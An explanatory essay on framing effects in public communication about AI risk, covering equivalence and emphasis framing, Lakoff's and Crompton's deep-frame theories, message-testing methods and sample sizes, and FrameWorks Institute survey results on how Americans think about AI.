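# How Framing Shapes Public Reception of AI Safety Risks

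## What framing is and how its effects are measured

Framing means presenting an issue in a way that stresses some of its aspects and so suggests what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers have studied it for decades, mostly on subjects such as welfare, health, civil liberties and war. People who want the public to pay attention to the dangers of artificial intelligence also have to choose what to stress. A campaigner can talk about chatbots that harm children, about lost jobs, about people's rights, or about systems that escape human control and cause deaths on an enormous scale. A campaigner who shares all of these concerns may have time to raise only one.

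An invented bill, which returns in other wordings in later sections, makes the choice concrete. Put as neutrally as possible, the law would require independent tests of the most capable AI systems before their developers release them. A reader learns from this what the law would do, and nothing about why anyone wants it, who has been careless or who would pay. (Even this wording is not perfectly neutral, since "independent" is a word most people like.)

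Definitions of framing usually start from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), where Entman wrote that to frame is to select some aspects of "a perceived reality" and make them stand out in a text, to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side. A frame need not do all four, but even a short one can. A campaigner who says "Companies are selling systems that no outsider has checked, which is reckless, so make them test first" defines a problem, blames companies for it, judges them and proposes a remedy.

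What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. According to Entman, American news coverage of the debate before the 1991 Gulf War offered two remedies, immediate war or sanctions with war probably later. The coverage rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait because political elites had tacitly agreed not to argue for it, so few members of the public adopted the idea.

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes frames in communication, which are the words, images and style a speaker uses, from frames in thought, which are what a person considers relevant to an issue. A framing effect occurs when a frame in communication shapes a frame in thought, which is not guaranteed. Scholars disagree about much else, and Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) concede in a long review, *The Psychology of Framing*, that the field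 has no single good definition of framing.

### Equivalence and emphasis

Equivalence framing means stating the same facts in logically equivalent words. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated its effect with the famous disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia read that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. The 152 students in one group were told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes, described by how many people would die instead of how many would be saved. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under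 the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, prospect theory, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each further gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before. If $v$ is the value a person puts on an outcome, then saving 600 is worth less than three times as much as saving 200, so that $v(200) > \tfrac{1}{3}v(600)$ and the sure thing wins. With losses the same flattening works the other way. Six hundred deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 for certain. The word "saved" invites people to start counting from everyone dead, and "die" from everyone alive. (The full theory also lets people weight probabilities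 unevenly, which pushes in the same direction here.)

People who respond to framing may be less irrational than they seem. *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, by Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, sets out an objection to the charge of irrationality that psychologists call information leakage. Speakers tend to choose positive terms when things are going well and negative ones when they are not, as when a sports commentator talks about a good team's wins and a bad team's losses. Failing 10% of safety tests is equivalent to passing 90%, but a listener who hears that an AI system failed 10% may reasonably infer from the speaker's choice of words that the result is poor, and one who hears that it passed 90% may infer the opposite.

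Changing only the verb can also change people's answers. Druckman cites American surveys from the mid-1970s in which 44 to 48% of people would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22% would "forbid" it. A poll that asks whether the invented law should "forbid" the release of untested AI systems may well find less support than one that asks whether it should "not allow" it, though both wordings describe the law accurately.

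Still, most framing in public debate is emphasis framing, in which speakers stress different true considerations about the same issue. People's views on a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether they hear about it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. In another study that Druckman describes, people tended to support more spending on the poor when they heard it would help poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they heard it would raise taxes. Supporters of the testing bill could likewise talk about safer products while opponents talk about cost and delay, without either side saying anything false.

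Researchers, like politicians, have mostly used emphasis frames. Sahn and colleagues cite a count of 372 political framing experiments published since 2000, of which only 10% concerned equivalence. Studying emphasis loses some precision. In the disease problem only the wording changes, so the wording must be responsible for the result. Two emphasis frames also differ in content, so when one is more effective, it is hard to tell whether the emphasis or a better argument was responsible. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar found the overlap with ordinary persuasion so serious that in *The end of framing as we know it* (2016) they urged scholars to abandon the general term. Scholars still use it, but the objection is relevant to AI, where nearly all comparisons are between messages with different content.

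### How a frame might change an opinion

Suppose a supporter of the testing bill tells a parent that untested systems may give children dangerous advice, and the parent then decides to support the bill. She may have already known and cared about this risk but not had it in mind until the supporter mentioned it. Or she may already have been thinking about both this risk and the costs to small firms, and the message persuaded her that children's safety was more relevant. Or she may have first learned of the risk from the message.

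*More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance* (Slothuus, 2008) reviews the evidence for each route. Scholars who tested the first, in which a frame makes a consideration come to mind more easily, could not support it. It had been the standard account for years, though scholars had suggested it more often than they had tested it. One test used response times to measure how readily ideas came to mind. According to Scheufele (2000), ease of access played only a minor role in the result, and most of the effect depended on how important people perceived a consideration to be.

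Researchers disagree about whether a message counts as framing if it works by giving people new information. *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* (Nelson, Oxley and Clawson, 1997) distinguishes framing from persuasion that works by changing beliefs. On a strict reading of that distinction, a message that tells people something new is persuasion, not framing. Slothuus thought this confused a message with its effects. Two people can read the same news story that presents a Klan rally as a threat to public order. One gives more weight to a worry she already had, and the other thinks of rallies as dangerous for the first time. It would be odd to say that only the first had encountered a frame.

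His own experiment, on attitudes to social welfare, suggests that how a frame works depends on the reader. Among people who were moderately aware of politics or had weak political values, frames worked by changing both the importance and the content of considerations. Among the highly aware, they worked only by changing importance. Frames did not shift the opinions of the least aware or of people with strong political values.

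It is unclear how this applies to AI. Most people have probably never considered whether an outside body should test an AI model, so a message about it is likely to give them new considerations, and what campaigners call framing may often be closer to teaching. But Slothuus could not shift the opinions of people who pay no attention to an issue.

### Worried, but about other things first

After showing people a message, researchers may measure several outcomes, and a message that succeeds on one may not succeed on another. Understanding can be tested by asking, for instance, what a bill would require. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue. Salience is how important they consider the issue relative to others, especially when no one has prompted them. Policy support here means favouring the bill. Action includes signing a petition, giving money, writing to a representative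 or changing a vote. Surveys mostly record what people say they would do, which takes less effort than doing it.

Concern and salience are the two measures most easily confused. A woman might tell a pollster that her worry about AI is 8 out of 10, then give 9 or 10 to each of ten other issues, including the cost of living, health care and jobs. AI would rank last of the eleven. If the pollster had begun by asking for the most important problem facing the country, she would have named the cost of living and not mentioned AI. Both answers would be honest. If a campaign video had raised her worry about AI from 6 to 8 the week before, her answer to the concern question would show a large effect, but AI would still rank last.

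(Entman's own use of "salience" is a different one. He means how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to the audience of a text. A danger can be highly salient in that sense, in a video that talks about nothing else, and remain low on everyone's list of issues.)

Framing can also affect concern and policy support differently. Sahn and colleagues ran experiments on a nationally representative sample of American adults, covering high school achievement, drinking water, marine pollution and access to hospital care. Some respondents read a fact about one of these problems, stated either as the share of people with a good outcome or as the share with a bad one. The negative version left people more worried and angry, and they judged the problem more serious and more deserving of government attention. Other respondents read about a policy, described either as increasing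 the good outcome or as reducing the bad one, and the wording made no difference to their support. These respondents had not first read the negative version of the problem, so the experiments don't show whether raising alarm about a problem increases support for a law to address it. The results do give reason to doubt that negative wording will raise support for a policy as much as it raises worry about the problem.

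### Survey experiments, MaxDiff and dial tests

A message test is a study that compares people's responses to several candidate messages. Much of the evidence on AI comes from three designs, which are used to answer different questions.

In a randomised survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages or to join a control group, which reads either nothing or a neutral description. Everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, party, prior knowledge and everything else, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the messages. Of the three methods, only this one can show that a message changed minds, and it needs the control group to do so. Without a control group, a researcher comparing two frames can learn that their effects differ, but not whether one raised support,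 the other lowered it, or both. The disease problem has this limitation because no group of students read a version that mentioned neither saving nor dying.

Survey experiments are known to lack realism, which can make them overstate framing effects. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, point out that people in political communication experiments are captive participants who rarely get to choose their information. Outside the survey, a person can scroll past a warning about AI or hear an industry spokesman give a different view right after it. Participants also usually answer within minutes of seeing the message, so researchers can't tell a lasting effect from one that fades within days. A less obvious problem is that experiments can also understate a frame's effect. If the control group has already seen the frame in the news, both groups have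 had the treatment, and the difference between them will be too small.

Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, is more efficient when there are many messages to compare. Each person sees a few messages at a time, perhaps four from a list of twelve, picks the most and least compelling, and repeats this with other sets. The simplest score is the number of "most" picks minus the number of "least" picks, divided by the number of times the message appeared. A message that appeared 400 times, with 180 picks as most compelling and 60 as least, scores 0.30. Making people choose is useful because people who rate messages one by one tend to call nearly all of them convincing.

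But MaxDiff only ranks messages against each other. Analysts commonly assume that each message $i$ has some appeal $u_i$, and that the chance of its being picked from a set is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every $u$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged because the addition cancels, so twelve excellent messages and twelve feeble ones can produce identical data. Also, when people call a message compelling, they often mean that they already agree with it, and a message that ranks first for that reason may have nobody left to convince. Winning a MaxDiff therefore makes a message a good candidate for a survey experiment, but it is not by itself evidence that the message changes anyone's mind.

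In a dial test, a group watches a video or listens to a speech, and each person turns a dial, or moves a slider on a screen, up when they like what they are hearing and down when they do not. The researcher plots the average second by second, often with separate lines for groups such as Republicans and Democrats. This is a good way to find the sentence where an audience's approval falls, which neither of the other designs can do. It does not measure whether anyone's opinion had changed by the end. Earlier sentences can also affect later ratings, so a dip at one minute may be a reaction to something said at fifty seconds. For a script about danger, it is also not clear which direction is good, because viewers may turn the dial down at the mention of mass death either because they find it absurd or because they believe it.

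### How many people a survey experiment needs

The disease problem produced a gap of 50 percentage points, and about 150 people in each group were more than enough to detect it. Message tests on political issues usually need to detect far smaller gaps.

Say researchers give 1,000 people the neutral description of the testing bill and another 1,000 a framed version. Support is 50% in the control group and 54% in the framed group. The standard error of that difference, which is roughly how far it would wander by chance if they repeated the study, is

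$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{1000} + \frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −0.4 to 8.4 points. It includes zero. These results sit as comfortably with a frame that does nothing as with one that adds eight points, and a campaign that announced a four-point gain from them would be guessing.

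To detect a true difference of 4 points reliably, which by convention means in 80% of attempts (researchers call this 80% power), each group needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.54 \times 0.46)}{0.04^2} \approx 2{,}450$$

people. With 1,000 per group the chance is only about 43%. What is worse, a study of that size reaches statistical significance only if the observed gap happens to exceed about 4.4 points, so if the true effect is 4, every significant result in its favour will overstate it.

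Comparing frames with each other is even harder. Distinguishing a frame that adds four points from one that adds six takes nearly 10,000 people per group, which most advocacy organisations cannot afford. Testing many messages also increases the risk of a false positive. If ten messages with no effect are each tested in a separate experiment, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will produce a "significant" result, and the organisation is likely to feature that result in its press release.

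## Surface frames and deep frames

A message test can show that one wording of the testing bill wins more support than another. George Lakoff, a cognitive linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, who advised American progressives, thinks campaigners expect too much from wording. In his view, a message works by calling up values and assumptions that its audience already holds, and a movement may need decades to build them. Campaigners who follow him call a lasting set of such values and assumptions a deep frame. The wording, images and topic of a particular message are its surface frame.

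If he is right, a slogan that appeals to national pride might win votes for the testing bill while strengthening attitudes that make an international treaty on AI harder to reach. An ordinary message test would not detect that harm, because it only measures support for the bill a few minutes after people see the slogan.

### Words, repetition and denial

Lakoff's theory begins with single words. In *Karen Handel’s “I Am Not a Crook Moment”*, Lakoff (2017) credits his late colleague Charles Fillmore with discovering that people understand every word through a frame, by which these linguists mean a structure of related ideas. For example, people must know roughly what happens in a hospital to understand "scalpel", so the word also brings surgeons, patients and operating rooms to mind.

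In *Simple Framing*, Lakoff (2006) applied this to "tax relief", a phrase the White House began using on the day George W. Bush took office. Relief implies an affliction, a blameless victim, a villain who causes it and a hero who takes it away. In "tax relief" the affliction is taxation, so anyone who defends taxes is cast as the villain. A listener absorbs all this without hearing any argument about what taxes pay for.

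In *Why It Matters How We Frame the Environment*, Lakoff (2010) holds that frames are physical circuits in the brain, and that repeating a frame strengthens its circuit's connections. Political language that people hear often enough comes to sound ordinary, but it still activates the ideology behind it, even in journalists who think they are being neutral.

Denying a frame also evokes it. Nobody can obey the instruction "Don't think of an elephant" without thinking of one, and Lakoff writes that when Richard Nixon said "I am not a crook", everyone thought of him as a crook. In another of Lakoff's examples, a television host asks a senator why he voted against tax relief when it creates jobs. If the senator replies that tax relief does not create jobs, he has accepted that taxes are an affliction. Lakoff advises never repeating an opponent's language, even to rebut it. On this view, a supporter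 of the testing bill who insists that it "is not a ban on innovation" would make everyone think about a ban on innovation.

The elephant example doesn't support this last step. Understanding a denial does require thinking about the thing denied, but a listener can think about something without believing it. Nixon's audience also had months of news about Watergate by which to judge him. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, gave Americans factual corrections on dozens of political issues and found that the corrections generally moved people towards the facts, with almost no evidence that they moved people away from them. Lakoff could answer that a person may accept a correction and still think in the opponent's terms. That is possible, but it is a weaker claim than his advice suggests, and a campaigner could accept it and still deny a damaging falsehood.

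Lakoff argued that new words do little for people who have no frames in place to make sense of them. He raised this objection when ecoAmerica, an environmental group, hired consultants to find better words for global warming. In his account, frames form a system headed by two moral outlooks, which he compares to families. In the "strict father" outlook, government enforces discipline and people are responsible for their own misfortunes. In the "nurturant parent" outlook, government protects people and acts on empathy. Many Americans hold both and apply them to different issues, so a campaigner can hope to activate either one.

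Critics have doubted that two outlooks are enough. In a reply published by Ivakhiv (2009) as *Brulle's response to Lakoff*, the sociologist Robert Brulle objected that societies contain many competing cultural models and that people acquire their attitudes through socialisation. *Lakoff's environmental frames vs Connolly's resonance machines* (2009), a blog essay, makes a related complaint, that a chain from word to circuit to reaction leaves no room for culture or for a person with feelings. This complaint is a little unfair, because Lakoff writes at length about emotion and about frames that become fixed in institutions. But neither of his two essays on framing reports any brain measurements, and most of his examples are phrases that he interpreted himself. Even a writer defending him in Grist, an environmental magazine, conceded that his mixture of philosophy, neuroscience and linguistics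 was not the dominant view in those fields.

### The circle of values

Lakoff wrote mainly for one side of American politics. In Britain, Tom Crompton, a strategist at the environmental charity WWF-UK, turned his theory into advice for charities of every kind. *Common Cause* (Crompton, 2010), written for five organisations including Oxfam and Friends of the Earth, addresses "bigger-than-self" problems such as climate change and global poverty. These are problems where the benefit to the person who helps is unlikely to justify their effort. The risk of an AI disaster would fit this definition well.

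Crompton combined Lakoff's frames with the work of Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist who had asked people in many countries to rate 56 values, such as freedom and wealth, by their importance as guiding principles in their lives. Schwartz sorted the values into ten types and arranged them in a circle. People who rate one type highly usually rate its neighbours highly too, while types on opposite sides tend to be uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Power and achievement, for instance, lie across from benevolence, which is concern for the people one knows, and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. Security, conformity and tradition lie across from independence and excitement. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009), report that more than 200 samples from over 70 countries support the pattern.

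Crompton also drew on a separate map of life goals, based on about 1,800 students in 15 countries. On this map, financial success lies almost exactly opposite "community feeling", the wish to make the world better. In poorer countries, financial success lies closer to health and safety, so the opposition may be weaker there. Crompton used the two maps together and called the helpful side intrinsic and the unhelpful side extrinsic.

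His argument has four premises:

1. A message activates particular values in the people who hear it, whatever its topic.
2. An activated value raises concern about other issues to which that value is relevant.
3. An activated value suppresses the values opposite it on the circle.
4. Values that people have activated again and again become lasting priorities.

A campaign can therefore succeed and still do harm. Crompton's example is solar panels sold as a visible status symbol. People may well buy them, but the appeal to status suppresses community feeling, and a society that hears many such appeals will care less about climate change, poverty and the other issues on the list. He made the same objection to selling green policy as a way for a country to compete. A campaigner who presents the testing bill as a way to "lead the world in AI" would make the same mistake.

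Applied strictly, Crompton's argument is also a problem for the phrase "AI safety". Security is one of Schwartz's ten types of value, and Crompton reports that people who give it high priority, like those who prize power, tend to worry less about human rights abroad and environmental damage. A message about keeping one's family safe from AI might therefore count as unhelpful even if it worked. Crompton did not discuss AI, and the correlation concerns how people rank security in general, so this raises a question about his theory but gives little reason to drop the phrase.

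A circle of correlations cannot support the third premise by itself, because it describes differences between people. People who prize wealth may care less about equality than others do, but this does not mean that reminding someone of wealth will make that person care less about equality than before.

### Priming a value and its opposite

Maio and colleagues tested this step. In their first experiment, 175 students at Cardiff University ranked 16 values by importance. A control group then memorised terms from a passage about memory. The other students saw an invented ranking, presented as the average for students at their university, with four values of one kind at the top, and explained why students cared about those four. Everyone then ranked 16 new values. Students who had seen loyalty, equality, helpfulness and world peace at the top placed other values of that kind, such as social justice,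 about 2.3 places higher than they had placed the first set. They placed wealth, influence and similar values about 2.6 places lower. The control group's rankings of both kinds of values hardly changed.

When some values rise in a ranking, others must fall, but nearly all of the drop here was in the opposed values rather than spread across all the remaining ones. This happened even though the invented ranking had placed the opposed values no lower than the unrelated ones. The result is good evidence that the circle describes something in how individuals think, but weaker evidence about campaigns. Telling students what their peers admire and making them write it down is a much stronger influence than a poster, and the students did the second ranking within the same session.

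The experiment that Crompton relied on most used a lighter touch. Psychologists call it priming, which means bringing an idea to mind in one task in order to see whether it affects behaviour in another. Maio and colleagues paid 112 students £4 each to memorise and sort words. One group had achievement words such as "ambitious", another had benevolence words such as "forgiving", and a control group had the names of foods. The students then spent five minutes on a word-search puzzle, after which the researcher said he had run out of money and asked whether they would take part in more research unpaid. The results, in standard deviations from the overall average, were:

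| Words the students sorted | Words found in the puzzle | Time volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.71 | −0.73 |
| Food (control) | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Benevolence | −0.54 | 0.85 |

Achievement words made students better at the puzzle and less willing to help. Benevolence words did the reverse, though the fall in puzzle scores was only marginally significant against the control. These are big effects for a few minutes of sorting words, and they deserve suspicion because the groups were small. Each had about 36 students, whereas a study needs about 63 per group for 80% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. Another experiment in the same paper, which primed independence or security and measured curiosity, produced weaker results. The two primed groups differed from each other in the expected direction, with scores of 0.46 and 0.24, but neither differed significantly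 from the control group's 0.36.

Other laboratories have also often failed to replicate priming studies. Maio and colleagues took the puzzle from an influential 2001 study by John Bargh and others, in which achievement words improved performance. Harris, Coburn, Rohrer and Pashler (2013) repeated that work twice, in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, and found no improvement either time. Crompton also cited experiments in which reminders of money made people less helpful, and researchers have had trouble replicating several effects of money primes too.

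Defenders of the method can point to *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten et al., 2016), which pooled many studies and found that word primes had a modest average effect on behaviour, and a larger one when people cared about the goal in question. Maio's students also spent several minutes on words they could plainly see, rather than being shown a word too briefly to read. It seems that thinking about a value can shift behaviour a little for a short time, but the effect sizes in the table are probably too large.

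Listeners can also argue with a campaign message. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this point in *Block That Metaphor!*, a 2006 review of one of Lakoff's books. Lakoff had suggested that progressives describe taxes as membership fees. Pinker replied that people notice where a metaphor fails, since a club will only stop serving you if you stop paying, whereas a government will send you to prison. If Pinker is right, a frame can draw attention to a comparison without forcing anyone to accept it. Lakoff answers such critics by saying that most reasoning is unconscious, so people examine far fewer frames than they think. Each view can be true of different messages. Few people stop to examine "tax relief", while a new and partisan campaign phrase is likely to get more scrutiny.

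### Car-sharing, recycling and status

Evidence that an ordinary message about one issue changes what people do about another would be more useful to a campaigner. *Self-interest and pro-environmental behaviour* (Evans, Maio and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments that tested this. Participants read about car-sharing. Some read that it saves money and others that it helps the environment, while a control group read neither. The researchers then recorded whether people recycled, which wasn't mentioned in the messages. People who had read the environmental reasons recycled more than the control group, while those who had read the financial reasons recycled about as much as the control group. In the second experiment, another group read both kinds of reason and recycled no more than the control group.

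This supports the premise that activated values spread, and it gives campaigners a reason not to put every available argument into one leaflet. But it does not show the collateral damage that Crompton warned about, because reading only about money failed to increase recycling but did not reduce it compared with reading neither message. Car-sharing and recycling are also both green behaviours, so a person could connect them without any deep frame, whereas the Common Cause argument requires an effect that extends from solar panels to foreign aid.

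Another worry is that appeals to shared values will reach only people who already hold them. Chris Rose, a British campaign strategist, sorts the public by underlying needs in *What Makes People Tick* (2011). "Settlers" want safety and belonging, "Prospectors" want success and the esteem of others, and "Pioneers" care about ideas and ethics. Campaigners are mostly Pioneers, and Rose thinks they lose everyone else by addressing them as fellow Pioneers. If a Prospector will install solar panels to impress the neighbours, the campaigner should welcome that.

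Crompton called it short-sighted to tailor a message to whatever values dominate in a segment of the public without asking whether those values help. He argued that nearly everyone holds both intrinsic and extrinsic values, and that a campaigner can appeal to the intrinsic ones even in people who put them second. Chilton, Crompton and colleagues later tried this in *Communicating Bigger-Than-Self Problems to Extrinsically-Oriented Audiences* (2012). They picked people who attached unusual importance to money, image and popularity, had them think for a few minutes about either intrinsic or extrinsic values, and interviewed them about problems such as climate change and poverty. Those who had thought about intrinsic values spoke more as though they had a duty to act. The study involved few people and measured how they talked, so it shows at most that such an audience can be reached. It does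 not show whether a campaign would reach more of them this way than by Rose's method.

Crompton's ideas also drew a political objection. *Finding Frames*, a report, applied them to global poverty. In response, *The Wrong Values*, a post on a University of Bath blog, took the report's message to be that the British public had the wrong values. The post recalled Bertolt Brecht's joke that a government disappointed in its people might dissolve them and elect another. Crompton had seen the danger of manipulation. He argued that no communication is free of values, so an organisation should say openly which values it is promoting and why. That deals with secrecy, but people can still object to a charity openly trying to change their values.

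### Whether the effect lasts

The argument depends most on the premise that repetition makes values last, because an effect that fades within hours cannot reshape a culture. This premise also has the least direct support. Crompton wrote only that it "seems" that repeated activation strengthens values. He cited studies in which people who watched more commercial television placed more importance on wealth and status, including some with evidence that television was the cause. He also cited evidence that law students came to care more about appearance and less about community service during their training. The psychologist Milton Rokeach had found that a single session of the kind Maio used, in which people confront a gap between their values and their idea of themselves, could change values for more than six months.

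These cases involve years of exposure, or an exercise designed to make people dissatisfied with themselves. A campaign message is brief and competes with many other influences on a person's values, which Bardi and Goodwin say probably include needs, temperament, culture, socialisation and personal experience. Crompton largely agreed that messages are only one influence, and he argued that living under a policy, such as a national health service, also shapes people's values. This may be the most persuasive part of his case, though it shifts attention from campaigners' messages to the policies they get passed.

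Rose's account predicts a different effect from the same appeal. He thinks people move on from a need once they have satisfied it, so a Prospector who gains enough esteem becomes more likely to turn into a Pioneer. Crompton thinks each appeal to status strengthens the wish for status. A study could test the two accounts by following people who had received status appeals for years and similar people who had received none. The two value experiments from Cardiff each took place within a single session, which is far too short to test this. Pinker's objection to Lakoff also applies here. He denied that cognitive science had shown that people absorb frames through sheer repetition, and argued that they remember what fits with the rest of what they understand.

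### Telling a deep frame from a message

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can observe a deep frame apart from the messages that supposedly express it. An analyst reads "tax relief", infers a deep frame about government, and then uses that frame to explain why the phrase succeeded. If a slogan fails, the analyst can say that the groundwork was missing, as Lakoff did in advance about ecoAmerica's new words, so neither a slogan's success nor its failure could count against the theory.

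Analysts also disagree about what the deep frames are. Lakoff describes two, each based on a model of the family. Crompton kept these and added two pairs, self-interest against common interest and rule by elites against participation by citizens. He acknowledged that the pairs rested on the judgement of experienced analysts and that researchers still had to validate them. Greenpeace's *Exercise* on levels of framing, a training sheet that credits Lakoff, lists freedom, justice, community and responsibility as deep frames that work "across political lines". In Lakoff's account, however, the moral systems divide the two political sides.

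The testing bill shows what an experiment could separate. Here are two invented messages on the same surface topic, children and chatbots, with different deep frames. The first appeals to self-interest:

> Your child talks to chatbots that nobody has checked. You deserve a product that is worth your money. The most capable AI systems should pass independent tests before release.

The second appeals to common interest:

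> Children everywhere talk to chatbots that nobody has checked. We look after each other's children. The most capable AI systems should pass independent tests before release.

The next two keep the common-interest frame and change the topic, first to hospitals and then to fraud:

> Criminals can use AI to break into hospital computers. We look after each other when we are ill. The most capable AI systems should pass independent tests before release.

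> Criminals can use AI to copy a grandson's voice and rob his grandmother. We look after each other's parents. The most capable AI systems should pass independent tests before release.

A survey experiment with a control group could easily show that one of the chatbot messages raised support for the bill more than the other, but not why. The deep frame might be responsible, or people might just dislike the phrase "worth your money". If the hospital message raised support more than the fraud message, the topic would be the likely reason, but one pair of messages cannot show that hospitals are a better topic in general.

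A better design would test both deep frames on chatbots, hospitals, fraud and a dozen other topics. For each topic, several writers working separately would each write a self-interest version and a common-interest version of the message. If the common-interest versions did better on nearly all the topics, no single phrase could explain the result. Before the experiment, other people could also rate how strongly each message expresses common interest. This would answer part of the charge of circularity, because the researchers would have identified the frame before they knew which messages worked.

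Even then, the common-interest versions might just be more persuasive arguments for this bill. The deep-frame theory differs in its predictions about other issues. After reading about AI, participants would answer questions on foreign aid or river pollution and fill in Schwartz's value survey, which measures values separately from the message. Crompton's theory predicts that the common-interest messages will raise concern about these unrelated issues and that the self-interest messages will lower it below the control group's. If only surface wording matters, that concern should not change.

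Such a test would be expensive because the effect on an unmentioned issue would probably be smaller than the effect on the bill, so detecting it would require even larger groups. Testing a claim about lasting change would require repeating the messages for months and surveying people long after the messages stopped. Even if every prediction came true, the experiment would show only that certain kinds of appeal change values in a certain pattern. It would not settle whether a structure in the brain deserves the name "deep frame", though a campaigner would not need to know that to choose between the two chatbot messages.

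## Describing AI as a tool, an agent or a race

A message about AI risk must state or imply what AI is, and that description affects which risks make sense to people. If AI is a tool, the risks come from careless makers and malicious users. If it is an agent that pursues goals, it may also do things that nobody asked for and nobody can stop. If countries are racing to build it, the obvious danger is that another country will build it first.

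The choice of description matters in law too. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, argues that policymakers' beliefs about what AI is determine what their regulations cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies they could draw on. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts American opinions of AI by whether people think well or badly of it, how capable they believe it is and how fast they expect it to progress. What she calls AI Doom combines a bad opinion of AI with the belief that it is powerful and improving quickly. Someone who thinks AI barely works may dislike it just as much, but has no reason to fear losing control of it.

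### What Americans already assume

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes four "cultural mindsets" that Americans bring to the subject. The institute is a non-profit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues. It uses "mindset" to mean a set of assumptions so familiar that people reason from them without noticing, which is close to what Lakoff's followers call a deep frame.

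People who think of AI as innovation assume that technology exists to make life easier and is therefore basically good. They think of digital assistants, and rarely of the scoring systems that public agencies use to make decisions about people. A poll in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* fits this optimistic view, since only 18% of Americans disagreed that AI would bring enormous gains by speeding up science and raising productivity.

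People with the "AI versus humans" mindset see AI as a rival that will take people's jobs and make them lazier and worse at relationships. People who see AI as a consumer product think the main unfairness is that some can't afford it. People with the last mindset, "bad actors, not rigged systems", believe AI is objective, so when it causes harm, they conclude that somebody must have misused it. They want to stop the culprit and see less need to regulate the industry.

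FrameWorks gives no figures for how common each mindset is, and it stresses that everyone holds several. Still, the list suggests a difficulty for campaigners who fear that AI will escape human control. The bad-actor mindset covers a terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon, but not a disaster in which everyone meant well. Only the AI-versus-humans mindset makes a takeover easy to imagine, and the institute wants to weaken that mindset because it makes AI seem more independent of people than it is.

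### What FrameWorks tested

The institute then looked for messages that would shift these assumptions. Its research involved 8,255 people, nearly all of them in three online survey experiments with 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 American adults. The others took part in a pilot survey, 100 short interviews and six focus groups of six people each. In the experiments, people read one short message, or nothing if they were in a control group. The researchers converted the survey answers to scales from 0 to 100.

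The methods supplement from the FrameWorks Institute dates the three surveys to between July 2022 and March 2023. It also dates the start of frame testing to December 2022 and describes focus groups from August 2023 as a source for the survey messages, so some of these dates must be wrong. In any case, the research ended in August 2024, before many people had used AI systems that act on their own.

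The three surveys tested 6, 12 and 14 messages, which leaves about 225 people in each group. With groups of that size, a comparison has at least an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if the difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. Each of the 32 messages could affect five sets of questions, which makes at least 160 comparisons. If no message had any effect, about eight of those comparisons would still be significant at the usual 5% level, and about 16 at the looser 10% level that FrameWorks uses for "marginal" effects. FrameWorks says it doesn't usually base recommendations on marginal effects alone, but the supplement mentions no correction for the number of comparisons.

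It publishes graphs of 12 results, chosen because they support its recommendations:

| Message | Belief measured | Change against control |
|---|---|---|
| "Garbage in, garbage out" (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −2.99% and −3.23% |
| "Garbage in, garbage out" (two versions) | Biased AI, or biased generative AI, causes harm | Four results, from 2.75% to 7.24% |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.42% and −6.23% |
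| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | 1.75% |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | 6.50% |
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −3.99% |
| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | 3.57% (marginal) |

All the changes are in the direction FrameWorks wanted, and most are small. The two messages about human involvement open with the statement that AI has no awareness or consciousness, then list the people who choose the data, design the system, check it and interpret its results. Either the opening statement or the list could have weakened the belief that AI can manage without people.

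A message that AI "echoes" the biases of society had little effect, while a version that blamed the unequal distribution of power had a clear effect. FrameWorks concludes that campaigners should pair the metaphor with a reference to power. But the researchers compared each message only with the control group, so they did not test whether the 4.75-point gap between the two versions could be due to chance. They also wrote "amplify" messages with and without the reference to power, which could have shown whether it helped a second metaphor, but the graphs give results for only one "amplify" message.

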